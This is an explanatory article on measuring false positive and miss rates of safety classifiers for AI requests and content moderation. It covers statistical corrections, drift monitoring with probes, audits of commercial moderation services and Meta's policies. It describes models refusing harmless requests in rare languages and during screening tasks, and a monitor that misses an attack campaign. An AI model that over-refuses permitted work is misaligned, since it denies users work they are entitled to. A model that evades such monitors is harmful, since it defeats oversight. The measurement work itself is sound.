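The service can also test the classifier with dangerous requests it writes itself. For example, it can send 200 requests that clearly belong in the strictest tier through the live system and count how many the classifier flags. If it flags 190, its estimated recall is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. This takes far fewer labels than searching random traffic for dangerous requests.

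The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It applies to real traffic if the planted requests resemble what attackers send, and staff can plant only the attacks they have thought of. Reusing past attacks doesn't fully solve this, because the company knows only about those that somebody noticed.

Planted cases can test human reviewers too. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026), three people checked 72 supposedly valid arguments, with eight known fallacies planted among them. Two reviewers caught seven and the third caught six, so even careful reviewers miss things. Eight cases are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, since catching seven of eight is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%.

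### Letting a stronger model do the labelling

A strong language model can label far more requests than people can, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a human-checked sample to estimate those mistakes and subtract them:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_j)-y_j\bigr)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's label, 1 for dangerous and 0 for harmless, and $y$ is the human label. The first term is the share of all $N$ requests that the model labels dangerous. The second is how much the model overstates that share on the $n$ requests that people checked.

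Suppose the model labels all 5,095 flagged requests and calls 120 of them dangerous:

1. The model's own estimate of precision is 120 out of 5,095, or 2.36%.
2. People check 500 of the flags at random. The model had called 12 of these dangerous. The reviewers agree on 10 and find none that it overlooked.
3. The model overstated the share by 2 in 500, or 0.40 percentage points.
4. The corrected estimate is 1.96%, or about 100 dangerous requests. The true number is 95.

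Adding the model's labels to the 500 human labels cuts the margin of error by more than half, from 1.2 points to roughly 0.55 points either way.

The method assumes that people check a random sample and label it correctly. The model doesn't have to be accurate, but an inaccurate one can widen the margin of error. If the model had wrongly called 4% of the flags dangerous, the margin would have been about 1.7 points, and the company would have got a more precise estimate from the human labels alone. Refined versions of the method give an unreliable model's labels less weight.

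Dangerous requests are rare among those the classifier didn't flag, so a random human check is unlikely to find them. If a stronger model marks 10,000 unflagged requests as dangerous, including all five that the classifier really missed, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would include only about 10 of the marked ones. It makes more sense for people to check all 10,000 marked requests, which would uncover the five misses. They still wouldn't see any dangerous request that both the classifier and the stronger model had judged harmless.

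### Correcting for imperfect labellers

If a company knows how often its labellers are wrong, it can correct their totals without relabelling anything. The standard correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as labellers.

Let $\theta$ be the true share of dangerous requests and $p$ the share that the labeller calls dangerous. The labeller recognises a dangerous request with probability $q_1$ and a harmless one with probability $q_0$. Then

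$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

A labeller who recognises 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly marks 1% of harmless ones as dangerous would call about 2.66% of the 5,095 flagged requests dangerous. The formula gives (2.66% − 1%) / 0.89, or about 1.87%, which is the correct figure of 95 requests.

The company could also apply the formula to the whole day's traffic, using reviewers who recognise every dangerous request but wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless ones as dangerous. They would mark 0.101% of the traffic as dangerous, and the formula would again give the right answer, 100 requests. But the company has to estimate the 0.1% error rate. With an estimate of 0.09%, the formula would give about 1,100 dangerous requests, and with 0.11% it would give about minus 900. Even to estimate the rate to within 0.01 percentage points, the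 company would need around 400,000 requests known to be harmless.

The correction therefore works well on flagged requests but hardly at all on raw traffic. It assumes the labeller makes errors at the same rates on live requests as on the cases used to measure those rates. A labeller tested on obviously harmless questions will probably do worse on the borderline ones that a classifier flags.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about labellers who do little better than guessing. The denominator $q_0+q_1-1$ is then close to zero, which magnifies every error. The reviewers above have a denominator of 0.999, but even labellers this close to perfect aren't accurate enough when dangerous requests are this rare.

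The paper also shows that using one set of labeller error rates to compare two models can bias the comparison if the labeller does worse on one of them. The same could happen when a company compares a classifier with its successor, because the successor's remaining mistakes may be subtler. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing a confidence interval with the corrected figure, and shows how to narrow that interval through the choice of cases used to measure the labeller's errors.

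### How the test set changes the answer

Even perfect labels leave open which harmless requests to test on. Sharma and colleagues ran their 2025 chemical weapons classifiers on four kinds of material:

| Test material | Result |
|---|---|
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions | 1.50% flagged |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA | 26.05% flagged |
| 1,000 real chatbot queries about chemistry, from WildChat | 3.4% blocked, beyond the 3.6% that the model itself refused |
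| 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai | refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |

The highest of these rates is almost 70 times the lowest, and each is correct for its own material. Most people on Claude.ai aren't asking about chemistry, so the last figure is a poor guide to what a chemist would experience. It is also imprecise. A rise of 0.38 points in 5,000 conversations is only 19 extra refusals, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The WildChat figure may be slightly too low, because the researchers had also used WildChat to set their thresholds.

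Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the exam questions at the same level of protection. The 26% may therefore be partly due to the classifier being too small to interpret advanced chemistry correctly.

The paper also describes several systems that are easy to confuse. The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version with similar coverage had a false positive rate of about 1.74%, and the 0.38-point figure comes from a later system that covered only chemical weapons. No tested system had both the prototype's record against human attackers and the 0.38-point figure.

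Harder negatives also raise measured error rates outside safety. The classifier in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* flagged 16.6% of the valid arguments in one benchmark, but 30 of 53 (56.6%) when human reviewers had confirmed the arguments were valid and the arguments used the same patterns of reasoning as the fallacies.

Fable 5's flag rate also depended heavily on the test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in one general index and flags on 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects. The rate was nearly 100% on the biology and cybersecurity questions that Vals AI used.

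### Requests, sessions and users

The only general figure that Anthropic gave when it launched Fable 5 was that the safeguards trigger "on average, in less than 5% of sessions". Suppose the true figure was exactly 5%. The share of requests flagged then depends on how long sessions are, and the share of users affected depends on how often each person comes back:

| Assumption | What 5% of sessions would mean |
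|---|---|
| One request per session | 5% of requests flagged |
| 20 requests per session, flags independent | about 0.26% of requests |
| 100 requests per session, flags independent | about 0.05% of requests |
| 30 sessions per user each month, flags independent | about 79% of users flagged at least once a month |
| 30 sessions per user each month, flags always on the same users | 5% of users |

Flags cluster in certain conversations and on certain people, so the true figure lies somewhere between the extremes. Fable 5's 5% of sessions and the 0.05% of requests in *Constitutional Classifiers++* are measured in different units, so they don't show that one system flags a hundred times as much as the other.

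A measured rate can change a lot with the unit counted. The heise article *ChatGPT*, about OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), reports that OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. A company could make the problem look small by quoting only the second figure, without saying anything false. The essay detectors' false positive rates were likewise higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submits several essays.

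Some researchers also use the term "false positive rate" for a different ratio. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses it for the share of a reviewer's flags that are wrong, which is one minus precision. A more structured prompt cut one system's false positives on machine learning papers from 12 to 9, but it also cut the total number of flags from 131 to 69, so the false positive rate by this definition rose from about 9% to 13%.

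Cases without a verdict can also distort an error rate. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested language models on screening genetic sequences for danger. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to screen 76% of the toxin sequences and 7% of the harmless ones. The measured recall differed about tenfold depending on whether refusals were dropped from the calculation or counted as warnings. Either choice is defensible, but readers need to know which one the researchers made.

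### Jev-Guard: high accuracy, many false alarms

A single accuracy figure can hide serious weaknesses. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, fast classifier that first selects the relevant policy from a tree of 73 and then judges whether content or an action is safe under it. The paper's main result is 93.72% accuracy on 7,033 test cases.

On a larger collection of 11,909 content moderation cases, including images, accuracy was 85.20%. The classifier missed only 1.76% of the unsafe cases but flagged 54.31% of the safe ones. From these three percentages one can work out that only about a quarter of the cases were safe:

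| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 8,800 | about 1,600 |
| Not flagged | about 160 | about 1,350 |

A classifier that flagged everything would have scored 75% on this test. If 99% of the cases had been safe, as in most real traffic, Jev-Guard's accuracy with the same two error rates would have been about 46%.

On cybersecurity material the pattern was reversed. The classifier flagged only 3.19% of safe cases but missed 21.17% of unsafe ones, with an overall accuracy of 93.77%. (In many of these cases, the question is whether a piece of code is vulnerable, so a missed case isn't necessarily a dangerous request.) In both domains, the less common kind of case had the higher error rate but little effect on overall accuracy. On a test that presents code in pairs, accuracy was exactly 50%, the same as random guessing.

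A service with several tiers also needs to know how serious a case is. Hu and colleagues tested a classifier on 1,466 descriptions of software vulnerabilities with four severity levels. It chose the correct level 15.28% of the time, while random guessing would average 25%. A company that used these grades to assign tiers would apply the wrong rules in most cases, even though the same classifier is over 90% accurate at separating safe from unsafe.

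They also tested a version that approves or blocks the actions of AI agents, and found no policy violations in 48 attack tasks, though they calculate that the true rate could be as high as 7.4%. Agents without any guard had no violations either, so the result doesn't show that the guard prevented any.

### Monitoring a classifier as traffic changes

An error rate measured in June may be wrong by September, because users' requests and attackers' methods change. The number of blocked requests is a poor way to detect this, because it stays the same when the classifier misses a new kind of harmful request.

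*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) instead uses probes that read a safety classifier's internal state to estimate the chance that each verdict is wrong. It uses one probe for "safe" verdicts, where the only possible error is missing something harmful, and another for "unsafe" verdicts, where the only possible error is blocking something harmless. In all 60 comparisons, separate probes led to better agreement with the written policy than a shared probe did. If the probes' probabilities are accurate for current traffic, averaging them gives an error rate for each kind of verdict without new labels.

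To test the monitoring, Sandoval and Topcu took recorded traffic that an open-weight classifier, Llama Guard 3, had judged. They added examples from a category of harm that the probes hadn't seen in training, and raised its share gradually from zero to 30%. They repeated this with ten categories, ten times each:

- The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic.
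- On clean traffic, it raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs.
- In a separate experiment, the researchers retrained the probes after each alarm on fresh cases that a language model had labelled under the written policy. This restored the earlier standard in 79 of 100 cases, at a median cost of 600 labels.
- Without a fixed label budget, the number restored rose to 87. Three of the 13 failures had succeeded under the fixed budget, with a different sample of cases.

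Detection alone isn't a strong reason to adopt the method, because a standard monitor that tracks the distribution of the classifier's scores also caught all 100 changes and raised no false alarms on the 90 clean runs. The monitor caught the changes slightly later, at 13.4% of traffic. The probes' main advantage is that a company can retrain them cheaply to correct the verdicts.

The larger difficulty is that dangerous requests are such a small share of traffic. In the running example, 11.5% of traffic would be more than a million requests a day. A campaign that raised the number of dangerous requests from 100 to 10,000 would change only 0.1% of traffic and would probably go unnoticed. The probes' probabilities were off by more than one percentage point on average, while the example's misses make up 0.00005% of unflagged requests. This kind of monitoring might work better on the small stream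 that a cascade sends to its second stage, where dangerous requests are much more common.

Sandoval and Topcu also simulated the changes, one category at a time, in short English exchanges. When they ran several campaigns in succession, two of the five sequences ended with a campaign that never set off an alarm. Without an alarm there were no new labels, so a company in that position couldn't have told whether the campaign was harmless. The probes also need access to the classifier's internals, which a customer using someone else's classifier usually doesn't have.

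### Why complaints are a poor measure

User complaints cost a company almost nothing to collect, and Anthropic says feedback helps guide its work on false positives. Complaints can reveal kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor way to count mistakes, because a user complains only after noticing a flag, deciding it was wrong and judging a complaint worth the effort.

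Suppose 2% of the running example's 5,000 daily false flags lead to a complaint, so the company receives 100 complaints a day. If it then improves the fallback model so that fewer people mind, and only 0.5% of false flags lead to a complaint, it will receive 25. Complaints have dropped by 75% even though the classifier makes as many mistakes as before.

The number of complaints can also rise because users start to see errors that were already happening. When Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden safeguards on frontier AI development visible, it told Fortune that users might experience more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Any rise in complaints after that would have reflected both new errors and old ones that had been hidden.

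Successful appeals have similar problems. In the example, 98% of the service's flags are wrong, but it could receive 100 appeals and grant only 60. The people who appeal aren't a random sample. Someone planning an attack may stay quiet, but so will a student who assumes the system is right, and some groups of speakers may be both more likely to be flagged and less likely to appeal. If a rule in the written policy is badly drawn, reviewers who follow it will also reject appeals from people it shouldn't cover.

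The company can address false positives by reviewing a random sample of flags, or by inviting a random sample of flagged users, including those who never complained, to explain what they were doing.

### What a credible error report contains

A useful report gives each figure with its unit, sample size and uncertainty. For the running example, it might look like this:

| Item | What the service could report |
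|---|---|
| Scope | All 10 million requests on a stated date, with the versions of the policy, classifier and threshold |
| Flag rate | 0.051% of requests, plus the shares of sessions and users |
| Precision | 10 of 500 random flags were dangerous: 2.0% (95% interval 1.1% to 3.6%) |
| False positive rate | About 0.05% overall, with separate rates for biology, security and other subjects near the boundary |
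| Recall on planted cases | 190 of 200: 95% (interval 91% to 97%), with the source of the cases |
| Misses in real traffic | None in 10,000 random unflagged requests, so up to about 3,000 a day |
| Labels | Who or what assigned them, the labellers' error rates on known cases, and the treatment of refusals and unclear cases |

The report needs both the planted cases and the random sample. If the planted cases resemble real attacks, recall is about 95%. The estimate from the random sample doesn't need that assumption, but it can't rule out a recall as low as 3%. A company that publishes only the 95% figure leaves out how much that figure depends on its choice of test cases. The intervals also describe only past traffic, so they guarantee nothing about a new kind of attack.

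Anthropic's announcements about Fable 5 fall well short of this. Anthropic announced the July cybersecurity classifier without saying how many more harmless coding requests would trigger it, and the August biology update without saying how many fallbacks remained or how many dangerous requests the new classifier missed. A company may have good reasons not to tell attackers which requests get through, but it could publish its overall recall and sample sizes without doing so.

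## What audits of content moderation classifiers found

Outsiders can measure a classifier's errors, even when the company publishes little about them, by sending the classifier texts whose correct labels they know and counting the mistakes. Researchers have done this for years with the classifiers that social networks and news sites use to find hate speech. These work much like the risk classifiers on AI requests, except that the score helps determine whether a text stays online.

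Most of these audits compare results across groups, because a classifier can do well on average and still do badly for some people. Suppose 10 of the running example's 100 dangerous requests are in languages that the developer hardly tested. If the classifier misses five of those 10 and catches the other 90, its overall recall is 95%, but its recall in those languages is 50%.

### African American English

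In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that widely used hate-speech datasets tended to label tweets in African American English as toxic, and that models trained on them learned to do the same. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that such tweets were up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

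The reference labels were therefore at least partly at fault, so a classifier that matched them perfectly could still have over-enforced on Black users.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found the same pattern in all five. A higher flag rate doesn't prove that the extra flags were wrong, because the tweets in the two dialects may have differed in content. Sap's experiment with annotators is better evidence on whether they were wrong.

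Developers can narrow the gap during training. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxic text while ignoring signs of dialect. This substantially reduced false positives on African American English and barely affected hate speech detection.

The gap is hard to measure because auditors rarely know who wrote a tweet. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) estimated dialect with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets. Such a model puts some tweets in the wrong group, which usually makes the measured gap smaller than the real one.

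### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five services that score text for website operators. The services come from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that runs Perspective. The researchers could see only the scores the services returned. They sent about five million queries in 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated the main experiments a few months later.

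They used four datasets, two with mostly explicit hate speech and two with mostly implied hate speech. An implied example might tie a person's worth to the melanin in their skin without naming a race. Each cell below gives the share of harmless texts flagged, then the share of hateful texts missed:

| Dataset | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (explicit, long) | 7.5% / 8.1% | 58.4% / 1.8% | 20.4% / 28.1% | 17.1% / 25.6% | 3.3% / 20.9% |
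| HateXplain (explicit, short) | 44.2% / 20.0% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% |
| SBIC (implied, real posts) | 12.9% / 25.1% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 21.8% / 55.0% |
| ToxiGen (implied, partly synthetic) | 7.2% / 51.9% | 39.1% / 35.5% | 16.4% / 63.9% | 5.6% / 33.2% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

(OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen looks like an error. Half of the texts were hateful, so the accuracy of 70.3% that the researchers also report would imply a miss rate of about 54%.)

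OpenAI's moderation service flagged 41% of the harmless texts in HateXplain and missed 53% of the hateful ones in SBIC. A site using it could silence some people too often and protect others too little under the same settings.

Google's service, which runs on the large language model PaLM 2, flagged more harmless text than any other service on every dataset. A more advanced model therefore doesn't guarantee fewer false positives. But these are services from 2024, and newer language models may do better.

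Some of the errors result from the threshold. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, but its AUROC there was 0.83, so its scores separated hateful from harmless texts fairly well. A lower threshold would have caught many more of them. The website operator usually has to choose the threshold, and only Perspective came with much guidance on choosing it.

The developer's own tests can also be too easy. Jigsaw reports AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues got 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw published, but only 0.70 on HateXplain.

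### Results by target group

The researchers then measured how well each service handled texts about eight groups. They mixed texts about one group with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset and calculated the AUROC. The results on ToxiGen were as follows, where 50% is guessing:

| Group the text is about | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 80% | 75% | 65% | 86% | 85% |
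| Black people | 68% | 66% | 66% | 87% | 75% |
| Disabled people | 80% | 41% | 68% | 93% | 82% |
| Women | 86% | 76% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Jewish people | 77% | 49% | 64% | 86% | 81% |
| Latino people | 71% | 73% | 57% | 86% | 72% |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 69% | 57% | 49% | 86% | 73% |
| Muslims | 75% | 50% | 61% | 85% | 86% |

Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. It also flagged nearly all harmless texts about disabled people, while most of the other services missed a lot of hate speech against them. Depending on which company's service it buys, a website can therefore flag harmless texts about a group or miss hate speech against that group.

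These groups are the people a text is about, who may not be the people who wrote it. The audit provides less evidence about writers. In a sample of false positives that the researchers read, dialect explained 7% of those from OpenAI and Amazon and 1% of those from Google. These are shares of errors, so they don't measure how often the classifiers flag speakers of African American English.

### Identity words and coded speech

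To find out why the services erred, Hartmann and colleagues took short sentences such as "Being gay is great", replaced the word for a minority with one for the corresponding majority, and compared the scores. Using 34 word pairs, they created 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts.

Words for gay people raised the hate score by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But sometimes a sentence about a majority group scored higher than the same sentence about a minority group. Averaged over the five services, "Being White is fun" scored 0.33 and "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21. The services also tended to miss hate speech against Asian and Latino people, perhaps because the training data contained few examples of it.

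The swap test has a big advantage over counting errors because auditors only have to decide whether the two versions of a sentence deserve the same score, not whether the sentence is hateful.

The researchers also masked many combinations of words in the misclassified sentences to estimate how much each word contributed to the error. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" pushed harmless sentences over the threshold. Hateful sentences often got through because of pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave".

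Finally, two of the researchers sorted 928 false positives and 1,086 misses by cause:

- Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% to 27% of a service's false positives, and descriptions of hateful events or topics 9% to 35%.
- Counter-speech, in which someone quotes or answers hate speech to oppose it, made up 6% to 9% of false positives.
- Implied hate made up 19% to 28% of misses, and unfamiliar names for the targeted group 8% to 15%.

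They also disagreed with some of the datasets' labels, judging 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives to be hateful and 7% to 12% of the supposed misses to be harmless. They were unsure about many others, so the error rates in the first table are less precise than they look.

### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

Meta commissioned BSR, a consultancy, to review how Facebook and Instagram had handled posts during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. BSR had access to Meta's internal data and staff. The Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had recommended such a study.

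Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. In its 2022 report, BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and had probably left up more violating content in Hebrew. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking reviewers in the weeks before the crisis. Both kinds of error occurred in both languages, including wrongful penalties for Israeli accounts and missed incitement against Israelis.

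BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Palestinian Arabic is less common, and the reviewers who labeled the training data may not have understood it well. Sap found the same labeling fault in American data.

Even a perfect classifier would have left some of the gap, because Meta's rules contributed to it. They restricted praise for organisations that the US government lists as terrorist, with no exception for what those organisations do as governments. Hamas governed Gaza, so Palestinians were more likely to break the rule when they discussed politics, and the penalties were especially severe. Human Rights Watch also names this policy as a cause of wrongful removals, based on its analysis of cases that users reported to it.

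Wrongful removals also left strikes on users' accounts, which made their later posts less visible. Users who didn't appeal kept the strikes. Meta (2024) has since stopped adding strikes for some unclear references to banned groups' attacks and ideologies, but it still removes the posts.

BSR could not calculate error rates, because nobody knew how much violating content there was in each country. Meta had no measure of under-enforcement. The lack of a Hebrew classifier made missed violations even harder to discover, because a company that doesn't scan posts in a language has few flags to review.

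### After the review

In its update on the recommendations, Meta (2023) listed a Hebrew hostile-speech classifier as complete. According to an article summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta admitted internally after war broke out in October that it wasn't using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data.

Meta also lowered the confidence it required before suppressing hostile speech from 80% to 25% for the Palestinian market, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept (2023). If these scores were true probabilities, the old threshold would mean that wrongly suppressing a post was four times as bad as missing a hostile one, while the new threshold would mean that a miss was three times as bad as a wrongful suppression. The relative weight of the two errors would have changed twelvefold.

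Meta could have justified the change without reweighing false flags against missed hostile posts if hostile posts had become 12 times as common relative to harmless ones. An increase that large isn't absurd, since the number of cases in May 2021 rose up to tenfold on peak days. But by setting a threshold for one market, Meta still put more of the false flags on people whose dialect the classifier probably handled worst. By contrast, Meta told the Oversight Board that it had lowered the thresholds for graphic and violent content in posts from both Israel and Gaza, in every language.

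In November 2024 Meta began sending Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand the dialect. Meta (2025) expects this to reduce errors but gives no error rates from before or after the change. For lack of resources, Meta also dropped a plan to track which groups hate speech targets. ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), a letter from 12 civil society groups, claims that Meta still removed too much content about Palestine and too little hostile speech in Hebrew. This is hard to check without error rates or data on the targets of hate speech. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* reports that Meta lacked the accuracy checks for Hebrew that it had for Arabic.

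### When the label is right but the model answers anyway

AI models' refusals also vary by language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three small open-weight models on harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that are common on the web, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in languages that are rare there, such as Swahili and Khmer. In the rare languages, they also refused 9.8% of harmless requests.

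Results differed widely between languages, which the averages don't show. The model Qwen2.5-7B refused 4% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones in Amharic. In Yoruba it refused 44% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, so its refusals were almost useless for telling the two apart.

Aziz and colleagues tested whether the models detect harm in these languages by building a harm score from the models' activations on the common languages and applying it to the others. Harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages. But harmful requests scored lower than in the common languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse.

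The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the activations and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each rare language. If the classifier labelled a request harmful, they shifted the model's activations towards refusal. Otherwise, they shifted them away from refusal. Refusals of harmful requests rose to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only to 12.7%.

They could now divide the remaining failures by cause:

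| Model | The classifier labelled the request harmless | The label was right, but the model still answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |

A better threshold would help Gemma most. It would help Qwen less, because about two-thirds of Qwen's remaining failures already had the correct label. In an AI service, a correct label is enough if a separate system blocks every flagged request. But if the label only makes the model more likely to refuse, as with GPT-6 Astra's stricter boundary, the developer also has to test whether the model refuses, and in which languages.

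These are small models, and a language model identified the refusals. Its labels matched those of human reviewers 92.5% of the time, but it tended to label responses as refusals when they were not. The exact rates may not apply to the strongest current models, but a developer can run the same test on any model whose activations it can read.

### Cross-check, a looser tier for selected users

Meta also sorted users directly through a programme called cross-check, which kept lists of politicians, celebrities, news publishers, business partners and others. Meta usually removed an ordinary user's post as soon as its systems found that it broke the rules, but it left a listed user's post up until people had reviewed it again. Those reviewers could apply exceptions that ordinary posts rarely got.

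According to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million errors a day. Meta couldn't give that many posts a careful second review and reserved it mainly for the people on its cross-check lists.

The Board found that decisions on these posts took more than five days on average, so a post that broke the rules stayed up while most people were likely to see it. Meta told the Board that it preferred to under-enforce its rules on these users because of the "perception of censorship". The Board concluded that the programme served business interests more directly than human rights, and criticised Meta for not showing that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

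A second review can be worthwhile, since wrongly silencing a journalist in a war zone does more harm than removing a holiday photo. This supports choosing users for it by how much an error would harm the public, so the Oversight Board recommended separate systems for users of public importance and for business partners. It also recommended hiding the most severe violations during the review.

Meta agreed to separate the two groups where possible, but argued that the distinction between them is often unclear. It refused to let users apply for a place, because bad actors might exploit the process, and it would not reveal who was on the lists. In 2024 it renamed the programme.

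AI companies' verified access programmes also loosen the rules for selected users, but specialists can apply to them. A company that runs one should still measure errors separately for verified users. Otherwise it can't tell whether vetting mostly removes false flags or mostly lets more harmful requests through.

### Meta's choice between the two errors in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for a user to report a post. Meta estimated that one or two of every 10 removals in December 2024 had been mistakes.

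Meta's integrity report for the first quarter of 2025 gives some evidence of the effects. Enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half from the previous quarter. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment rose slightly. The company attributed these increases partly to more people sharing such content.

The classifiers may not have improved, because if a company removes half as many posts and the same share of removals is wrong, the number of mistakes also halves. Violent content rose by roughly 40%, though the absolute increase was small. Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in the same month, so counts of hate speech from before and after the change aren't comparable.

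Waiting for reports makes sense when an unreported post does little harm and the people who see it can recognise the problem. It works less well for abuse in a closed group whose members all approve of it.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and the possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. But "error rate" can mean several things. Suppose the service in the running example receives 100 appeals against the day's 5,095 flags and grants 60 of them:

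| What the service calls its error rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong flags as a share of harmless requests | 0.05% |
| Successful appeals as a share of all flags | about 1.2% |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 60% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | about 98% |

Two platforms' figures are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula and found their errors in the same way. The Commission has introduced common reporting templates, which help with the layout, but overturned appeals still aren't equivalent to errors found in a random sample. Neither figure measures how many violations a platform missed.

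The breakdown by language would not have exposed the problems BSR found, since neither Arabic nor Hebrew is an official EU language. It does not separate dialects or target groups either. The Act also gives approved researchers access to data from the largest platforms, but Hartmann and colleagues note that this access did not cover Jigsaw, even though it belongs to Google.

### Applying the lessons to AI requests

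The swap test also works well for classifiers that score AI requests. An auditor can send the same harmless request in two dialects or languages, or replace "the flu virus" with a more alarming pathogen where the answer would be equally harmless, and compare the results. Developers can also check whether scores shift between languages and adjust the thresholds. In the study by Aziz and colleagues, 64 examples per language were often enough for this adjustment to help. Reviewers of flagged virology questions need to know virology, just as reviewers of Arabic posts need to know the dialect.

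Outsiders would find the comparison harder than Hartmann and colleagues did, because most AI services reveal only whether they intervened, not the classifier's score. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.05% for one dialect and 0.1% for another. An auditor would need about 47,000 harmless requests in each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With access to the scores, a few hundred matched pairs might be enough.

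Relying on user reports to catch what a classifier misses works poorly for AI requests. Any of the many people who may see a hateful post can report it, but usually the only person who sees a model's answer to a dangerous request is the user who wanted it. A miss may also do much more harm, so Meta's reasons for accepting more misses of less severe violations don't apply to requests about biological weapons.

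False flags on identity words affect people because of their religion or sexuality, while those on words such as "genome" and "exploit" mainly affect people because of their work. A biologist can apply for verified access, but no similar remedy would be acceptable for users whose dialect triggers flags. Equalizing error rates across groups isn't a simple alternative, because equality on one measure can rule out equality on another.

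Hartmann and colleagues could freely send hateful sentences to moderation services because those services exist to check such text. An auditor who sent thousands of dangerous-looking requests to an AI model might lose the account, and on Anthropic's API might also pay for some of the blocked requests. Independent audits on that scale will probably require companies to give researchers accounts on which flags are recorded but carry no penalty.

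## What the dispute over recidivism scores established

An argument about COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States, led to the proof that equality on one measure can rule out equality on another. The company Northpointe developed COMPAS, which stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the scores are based on 137 questions, some answered by defendants and the rest from criminal records.

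One of the COMPAS scales rates the risk of recidivism, meaning a new offence, from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County, Florida, uses COMPAS mainly when deciding whether to release someone before trial. A judge sees the score and can ignore it, whereas a request classifier usually applies its rule directly.

### ProPublica's error rates

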